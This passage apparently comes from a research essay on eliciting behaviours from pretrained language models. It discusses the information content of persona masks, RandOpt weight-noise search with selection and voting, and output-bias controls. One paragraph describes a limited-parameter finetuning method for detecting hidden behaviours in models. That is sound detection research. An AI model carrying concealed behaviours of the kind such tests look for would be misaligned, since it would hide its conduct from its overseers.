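Over all nine behaviours, the trained vectors scored 0.68, while the best vectors extracted from average activations, as persona vectors are, scored 0.17. The scoring probably favours trained vectors, but the gap is large enough to suggest that averaging often misses a good direction. Ye's masks also come from average activations, so a failed persona mask is weak evidence that the model lacks the persona.

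### How much information is in a mask?

Someone who could choose any 40% of a model's weights to keep would have a huge number of options. For each weight, specifying the choice takes

−0.4 · log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 · log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.97 bits

A mask with one bit for each of 13 billion weights takes up about 1.6 gigabytes, so it could contain far more than a persona. Ye's introvert and extravert masks differ in about 1.3% of positions, but recording an arbitrary set of that many differences would still take about 170 megabytes, which also leaves plenty of room for a persona.

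But Ye and colleagues computed each mask from 128 sentences with a fixed rule, rather than choosing it freely. Anyone with the model, the rule and the sentences can recompute the same mask, so given the model, the mask contains no more information than the rule and the sentences. At 25 tokens each, the sentences come to 3,200 tokens. If the model can compress them to 4 bits per token, they take about 1.6 kilobytes, a millionth of the size of a freely chosen mask. Even if every sentence had the maximum length of 512 tokens, the total would be about 33 kilobytes.

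For other masks, it can be shorter to list the choices than to store the examples:

| Mask | Information if chosen freely | What the researchers used to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: keep 40% of 13 billion weights | 1.6 gigabytes | 128 sentences |
| Orgad and colleagues: remove 40,000 of eight billion weights | 95 kilobytes | 824 examples, plus held-out data |
| Kim and colleagues: keep 75% of the 459,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | 47 kilobytes | 20,000 examples |
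| Shapira and colleagues: remove 1,000 of eight billion weights | 3 kilobytes | 512 examples |

The shorter of the two descriptions sets an upper limit on the information needed. Kim's masks came from 20,000 examples, but each mask can contain at most about 47 kilobytes of information. By contrast, listing the mask that let a random network recognise photographs takes about 7.6 megabytes.

These limits make it very unlikely that a persona mask supplies the model's ability to write as an introvert. A few kilobytes of sentences can't hold the grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of people that such writing needs. Measured by task complexity, nearly all of that ability comes from the pretrained model.

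By the same measure, Ye's questionnaire results are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem, because it concerns tasks that are complex without the model. The Myers-Briggs questionnaire has only about 70 questions with two answers each, so a list of 70 bits could produce any of the 16 types without a language model. The 200 questions about power-seeking would take 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Passing such a test with a few kilobytes of help is therefore unremarkable. Holding a long conversation in character with the same amount of help would be stronger evidence, because no short program could do that by itself.

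### What the examples contribute

The few kilobytes of sentences used to find a mask can still add information that the model lacked, because an entire character sketch fits into 2 kilobytes. If the persona were an invented person with unusual opinions, the mask might record some of those opinions, as the shift adapter recorded the entries of a table. A low total shows that most of the ability came from the model, but it doesn't show that the persona did.

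In Ye's role-play test on *Friends*, masks made from five examples gained about 60% as much over prompting as masks made from 100 examples. Returns that diminish this quickly are typical of elicitation. But the test was small, and some of the early gain might come from pruning in general, which would need no information about the character.

Researchers could also calculate an EDL for masks. They would make a mask from the first sentence, measure how many bits it takes to encode the second with the masked model, remake the mask from both, and so on. If the gain per sentence fell from the start, that would point to elicitation. A rise would suggest that the model was learning something from the sentences.

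One can separate the examples' contribution from the model's more directly by giving the same examples to a model that lacks the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses this idea to search for hidden behaviours. It trains a random fraction p of a model's weights for 100 steps, scores how strongly the behaviour appears on new prompts every ten steps, and divides that score by the one reached when all weights are trainable. It then repeats the measurement on models of similar size that are thought to lack the behaviour, and with control behaviours. If the suspect model picks up the behaviour at a much smaller p than the other models do, the examples can't explain the difference, because every model was trained on the same ones.

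Researchers could run the equivalent test for masks by training only one of two copies of a model on stories about an invented character. They would then make a mask for each copy from the same 128 sentences and ask the masked copies about situations that the sentences don't mention. If only the trained copy answered as the character would, the mask would be bringing out something already in the weights. If both did, the sentences alone would have been enough to produce the behaviour.

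## Are better versions of a model common near its pretrained weights?

A model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and masking and fine-tuning both move the model to another point. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took small steps in random directions from the pretrained weights and found that, around large models, many nearby points do better at a given task than the pretrained model. They call such a neighbourhood a thicket. A later study reproduced their gains but got similar ones without changing any weights, which affects how one should interpret experiments with masks.

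### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, uses no gradients:

1. Make 5,000 variants of the model by adding random noise to every weight. Each variant is θ′ = θ + σε, where ε holds random numbers from a normal distribution and σ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Have each variant answer 200 training questions, and keep the 50 variants with the highest scores.
3. Give each new question to all 50 and take the most common answer.

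These are some of the accuracies before and after, in per cent. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and Countdown asks for a calculation that turns some given numbers into a target:

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | Countdown, before | Countdown, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 39.9 | 54.1 | 19.8 | 35.3 | 0.1 | 8.4 |
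| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79.8 | 87.1 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 82.9 | 89.5 | 60.6 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8 | 86.7 | 47.0 | 59.5 | 10.8 | 63.6 |

With equal training compute, RandOpt matched or beat reinforcement learning in most tests. However, RandOpt combined 50 answers per question, while the reinforcement-learning models gave only one. On Countdown with the OLMo model, voting over 50 answers raised the reinforcement-learning models' accuracy to about 79%. Some of RandOpt's gains also came only from formatting. In Gan and Isola's breakdown of the GSM8K results for the three-billion-weight Qwen model, 19.0% of the questions became correct only because the answer was now in the expected format. RandOpt also solved another 12.3% that the original model had got wrong.

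RandOpt resembles the search for a subnetwork in that both look for a fixed change to the weights, the same for every input, that brings out something researchers suspect the model can already do. Each RandOpt variant comes from a short random seed, so recording which 50 of the 5,000 to keep takes only about 400 bits. Because RandOpt adds so little information, nearly all of the ability must come from pretraining. It is still unclear whether the original weights can also show this ability or whether one has to move to nearby weights to find it.

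### Density and specialisation

Gan and Isola define the density of good variants as the probability that a random variant beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on a task. They tested 500 variants of each Qwen2.5 model. From the smallest model (half a billion weights) to the largest (32 billion), the share of variants that at least matched the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. Around random weights, RandOpt scored close to zero at every size.

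A share near 50% is expected when the noise is small enough. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, consider noise δ so small that the score changes almost linearly, by a · δ, where a is the direction that most improves the task. For random noise, a · δ has a standard deviation of σ‖a‖, however many weights the model has. Half of all variants then improve the task a little, and the best of N improves it by about σ‖a‖√(2 ln N). A small model falls short of 50% if the same amount of noise damages it more. The rise in density with model size may therefore partly reflect larger models' tolerance of noise. Gan and Isola found the same trend when they required a gain of 5%, which is better evidence that substantially improved variants become more common as models grow.

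They also claim that the variants are specialists, which improve at one task and get worse at others. They ranked 500 variants on each of seven tasks, averaged the correlations between the rankings, and subtracted the average from 1. A result of 0 means that the variants rank in the same order on every task, and 1 means that a variant's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on another. The result rose with model size, but it would approach 1 if the variants hardly differed in ability and the rankings were mostly luck. A general trade-off between tasks would raise it above 1, to at most 1.17 with seven tasks. In Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's linear case, choosing a variant for one task has no effect, on average, on unrelated tasks.

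### Similar gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) ran the original code and confirmed that the gains are real. They then added noise to less and less of the model. On Countdown, noise in all the weights raised the OLMo model's accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Noise in just one component of the model's first block, such as a single attention table, produced at least 85% of that gain.

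Finally, they left every weight alone and changed only the output scores, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Each variant adds its own random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary:

ℓ′ = ℓ + σε

The numbers in ε stay the same for every word and every question, so one variant might always lean slightly towards "so" over "thus". Selection and voting work as before. These are the accuracies on MATH-500 with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

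| Setting | Unchanged model | Noise in all weights | Fixed output bias | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 variants, answers up to 2,048 tokens | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| 5,000 variants, answers up to 2,048 tokens | 63.3 | 80.7 | – | 77.7 |
| 5,000 variants, answers up to 1,024 tokens (original code) | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |

For the last column, the unchanged model answers each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling, and its most common answer is scored, with no variants or selection involved. The output bias led weight noise by 20 of the 300 test questions in the first row but by only eight in the last.

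Using the original code and 5,000 variants for each method, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The output bias did better in three of the other six, all in mathematics, and worse in three, which involved ordering the sentences of a story or classifying chemical reactions.

The chemistry test also shows that selection can reward trivial behaviour. Weight noise raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, exactly what it would get by always naming the most common type of reaction. The output bias also reached 31.9%.

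### Diversity, selection and voting

Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to three steps: noise makes the variants answer differently, selection removes the bad ones, and voting combines the answers of the rest. None of these steps requires an expert near the pretrained weights.

Voting alone can greatly improve accuracy, even when no single variant is reliable. Suppose the unchanged model gets a question wrong, but each variant has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong ones. A vote among 50 variants will be right more than 99% of the time, because the wrong votes are split. *Neural Thickets* reported that RandOpt did better than sampling and voting. In Dufour's tests on the OLMo model, however, sampling and voting came close to weight noise on most tasks and sometimes beat it.

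Selection matters more when a model is unreliable. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, sampling and voting reached 24.9%, compared with 33.2% for weight noise and 40.4% for the output bias. Selection can help only if a variant keeps the same tendencies across questions. Weight noise and a fixed output bias stay the same from one question to the next, but ordinary sampling draws new random numbers for every word, so scoring well by luck on the 200 training questions has no bearing on later answers.

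Dufour and colleagues argue that these gains don't require useful structure near the pretrained weights, but they don't rule out that such structure exists. Their language experiments only cover models with up to seven billion weights, and larger models may have nearby experts whose effects an output bias can't reproduce.

### How good is a single variant?

If the neighbourhood is full of experts, the best variant should do well without a vote. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, tested this with 1,000 random variants of Qwen2.5 models:

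| Weights and task | Unchanged model | Best variant alone | Vote of the best 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 53.6 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 61.5 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Countdown | 12.2 | 14.6 | 36.0 |
| 3 billion, Countdown | 15.5 | 18.9 | 50.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the vote. Part of the reason is that the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good. In one search on GSM8K, the top variants' scores on the 200 selection questions climbed from about 80% to 88%, while their accuracy on new questions stayed flat. Luck can produce a rise of that size. If 200 equally good variants each had an independent 80% chance on every question, the best of them would score about 88%. (Real variants tend to get the same questions right, so luck would spread their scores less.)

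Experiments with a different noise pattern give more evidence that voting matters. In *Modular Norm RandOpt*, Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) scaled the noise to suit each part of the network. On GSM8K, a vote of 25 such variants, without any selection, beat a vote of the best 25 of 300 ordinary ones. They estimate that a higher density of good variants would have reduced the number needed by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8. Most of the gain came from a better distribution of votes for the right answers.

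There is also some evidence of structure in the weights. When Cendra and colleagues replaced random guessing with a search that learns from earlier scores, one of ten runs found a variant of a three-billion-weight model that scored 34.5% on Countdown by itself, more than double the unchanged model's score. They couldn't find that region of the weights again. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the noise in successful variants shares a reproducible pattern in all 25 cases examined. Some shared pattern is expected, though, because selecting variants that do well on a task favours noise in directions that improve performance on it.

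### Why some models have more experts

Gröger and colleagues tested variants of 18 models one at a time, so voting among variants cannot explain any gains. For each model they drew 300 variants at each of several noise sizes, kept the best 20, and retested those on 64 new questions. They counted a variant as an expert if it gained at least 10 percentage points and still wrote fluently.

On GSM8K, experts were found in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested variants qualified, but the share ranged from 87% in two Qwen models to at most 3% in ten others. At least four of the 12 successes therefore rest on shares of 3% or less, and with only 64 questions they could be luck. Size did not determine the share, which was 87% in a Qwen model with three billion weights and 12% in one with 27 billion.

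Their explanation uses the constant vectors they had trained to bring out particular behaviours. They rescaled and rotated each vector to measure how much it could change before losing half its effect. Some behaviours tolerated large changes, which makes random noise more likely to produce them. Across nine behaviours, the search found no experts in the quarter of cases that tolerated the least change, but found one in 17% of the quarter that tolerated the most.

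The search found no expert in any model for answering in French, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic. The trained vectors produced these behaviours to some extent, so a small trained change can produce a behaviour that is too rare for random search to find. Gröger and colleagues did not run the same search with output biases, so their results don't show that the experts depended on changes inside the network.

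### An output-only control for masks

Researchers who study masks also often choose among many candidates, either by training the mask or by trying several and keeping the best. A gain found this way doesn't necessarily show that the model contains a subnetwork for the behaviour. This objection applies less to Ye and colleagues' masks, which come from a fixed rule.

The natural control is to run the same search over fixed output biases, which shift the full, frozen model's preference for certain tokens by the same amount on every input. Researchers would draw as many biases as they had candidate masks, score them on the same examples, keep the same number and test them in the same way. If they had trained the mask, they would train the bias on the same data. If the biases did as well as the masks, the gain would not be evidence of a special subnetwork. A mask that did clearly better must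 have changed something that a fixed bias can't reproduce.

This control would be particularly useful for personas, because a preference for certain words can be mistaken for a persona. An automatic scorer might rate a model highly as a pirate just because it was biased towards "treasure" and "matey", even if the model's opinions and decisions stayed the same.
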